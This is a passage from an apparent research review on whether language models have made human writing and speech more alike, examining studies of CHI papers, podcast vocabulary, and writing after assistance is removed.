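| "We", "our" and similar, per 10,000 words | 177 | 153 |
| Hedges such as "may", per 10,000 words | 96 | 98 |
| Variation in sentence length within a paper | 0.54 | 0.54 |

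The first five measures changed more than they had between any earlier pair of consecutive three-year periods. Hedging and sentence-length variation barely changed.

ChatGPT can't have started all of this. Kosch and colleagues estimate that the use of long words began to rise in 2021, in papers submitted in September 2020. Reading ease fell by 4.0 points between 2020 and 2023, then by another 9.7 points by 2026. The researchers conclude that language models sped up an existing trend. That's plausible, but CHI also replaced its page limits with a word limit in 2021, and it grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, which brought in many new authors. The study didn't follow the same authors over time.

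A change in the papers' topics is a less likely explanation, because a classifier could distinguish papers from 2021–2023 from those from 2024–2026 using function words alone. Given one paper from each period, it would pick out the later one about 86% of the time, compared with 58% when the dividing year was 2014.

Kosch and colleagues also conclude that CHI prose "did not homogenize", mainly because its vocabulary became more varied. But MTLD, their vocabulary measure, captures variety within each paper, not differences between papers. They present the result as contradicting Sourati and colleagues, though both studies found that vocabulary became more varied. Sourati and colleagues found that the averages of their complexity features, several of which measure vocabulary diversity, rose as the variance between texts fell.

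The CHI study's best measure of convergence is how many phrases papers share. Kosch and colleagues repeatedly drew 25 papers from each year, took the first 2,000 words of each, and counted the four-word sequences that appeared in at least two papers, excluding the publisher's permission notice. Shared sequences made up 0.37% to 0.41% of the total from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in each year from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. This small convergence is weak evidence that models made the papers more alike, because it started before ChatGPT and disappeared when AI use was probably at its highest. Shared phrases are also only one aspect of style, and the study doesn't report whether papers from the same year became more similar in others, such as sentence length or function words.

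The researchers also tracked words that earlier studies had linked to AI. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same years. The rise in 2024 was about the same in papers that never mentioned language models, so it didn't come from authors quoting chatbots.

Kosch and colleagues think "delve" declined because newer models use it less. They reason that authors hiding their use of AI would have dropped the other telltale words too, but those authors might have known only about the most notorious ones. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Mak and Walasek in which eight telltale words became more common in student reports between 2023 and 2024, then less common in 2025, possibly because students were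 trying to disguise their use of AI. Neither set of word counts can show whether a model wrote the text, a model edited it, or the author had picked up the word.

### Models' favorite words in conversation

Speech can help separate these explanations, because people can't paste a model's words into a spontaneous conversation. Conference talks are a weaker test, because speakers may read from a script that a model helped to write. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words typical of model output, such as "significant", had become more common in both abstracts and talks at machine learning conferences.

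Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, began with academic talks on YouTube and later added podcasts to study unscripted speech. They trained a classifier to recognize unscripted episodes by signs such as hesitations and filler words, and kept 824,634 of them. The classifier agreed with human judgments about 90% of the time, so some scripted episodes probably remain.

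To find the words that models favor, the researchers had GPT models polish, improve or rephrase human texts, then compared word frequencies before and after. The list therefore consists of words that editing tends to add. For each word, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that models neither favor nor avoid. They chose the weights so that the mix followed the word's popularity before ChatGPT, then used the mix to estimate how popular the word would have been without ChatGPT.

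Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was 44% above the estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The share was 32% above the estimate for education and 31% for business, but only 9% for a general sample, and for sports it was 7% below. The rise was temporary. In the last six months of data, which end in April 2026, the share was 15% below the estimate for science and technology and 35% below it for the general sample.

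Words other than "delve" also became more common after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that models favored most, 28 rose, 13 of them by a statistically clear margin, and only 2 clearly fell. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common after "delve" had declined.

This is fairly good evidence that some speakers adopted models' words, but it doesn't show how they picked them up. A podcast guest could have learned "delve" from a chatbot, from articles that a model had edited, or from another guest. Yakura and colleagues also acknowledge that ChatGPT may have affected the words in the synthetic control, and that podcast hosts and their guests aren't typical speakers.

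When a rare word becomes more common, that isn't evidence of convergence either, because speakers become slightly less alike in whether they use it. If a fraction p of speakers use a word, the chance that two random speakers differ in this way is 2p(1 − p), which rises until half of them use it. If the share of speakers who use the word grows from 1% to 1.5%, that chance rises from about 2% to 3%.

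In an experiment with 496 people, Yakura and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's word choices directly influence how people speak. Each person played a game in which a chatbot described pictures using one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", and the person then described them aloud. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot, using its synonym 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people said they had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

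Because the researchers assigned the synonyms at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But three minutes is a short delay, and people were describing the new pictures for a future player of the same game, which gave them some reason to keep using labels that had worked. The effect was also about as large as in studies of people talking to each other. Chatbots may differ from human partners because so many people talk to the same few. Two people will sound more alike if their chatbots used the same word, such as "mug", and less alike if the words differed.

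### Writing after the assistant is taken away

Few experiments have had people write without a model after a period of using one, and none of those described here measured whether participants' unaided prose had become more alike in style.

The best-known study is probably *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), which lasted four months. Over three sessions, 18 people wrote essays with a language model, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. Eighteen of the 54 returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the model wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it.

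Kosmyna and colleagues report that essays from the same group used similar names, word sequences and topics. These similarities are mostly in ideas and phrases, and the model group still had its assistant in the first three sessions. The main result from the fourth session is that people who had previously used the model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions when they wrote alone, but brain recordings can't show whether a person's sentences have come to sound like a model's.

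Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that the study is too small to support its conclusions. They calculate that it would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, and point out that some comparisons of essays on one topic rest on two to four essays per group. People in the fourth session also returned to essay questions they had seen before, and no group did so without switching tools, so practice could explain some of the changes. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports similar warnings from scientists about reading too much into the experiment.

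The evidence is slightly better that people's ideas can remain more alike after they stop using ChatGPT. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 61 students did creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a household object. They all worked alone on the first day. For the next five days, 31 used ChatGPT while 30 continued alone. Everyone worked alone on the seventh day and again about a month later.

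On the first day, the average similarity of ideas was 0.35 among the students who would later use ChatGPT and 0.36 among the others. A month later, it was 0.39 among the former users and 0.33 among the students who had always worked alone. The gap is small but statistically significant. Similarity was measured with an embedding for meaning, so the result shows that people listed similar uses for a sponge, but not that they described them in a similar style. The paper's tables also give conflicting results on whether the former users' ideas were more novel in that last test, so the rest of the analysis calls for some caution.

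A larger experiment found much less sign of convergence or carry-over. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. About a week later, 205 of the students wrote another essay on the same topic without help.

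Even in the first session, essays by students who could use AI were no more alike than essays by students who could not, although a detector classified 22 percentage points more of their text as AI-generated. Only 29% of the students with AI access had asked ChatGPT to draft text and 23% to edit it, while 56% had asked it to explain something. The similarity measure also mainly captured content, so it might have missed essays becoming more alike in style.

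In the unaided essays a week later, the groups no longer differed in how much AI-generated text their essays contained. Graders rated the essays by students who had used AI slightly higher, especially for use of evidence and for writing style and clarity. Those students may have learned something about writing, but they also knew more about the topic, which makes it easier to write clearly.

The detector's result suggests that students hadn't started to write like ChatGPT in any obvious way. It's weaker evidence about small changes, because developers design detectors not to flag human prose, including prose by people who have picked up a few of a model's words. A single session of up to 35 minutes is also a weak test of what years of regular use might do.
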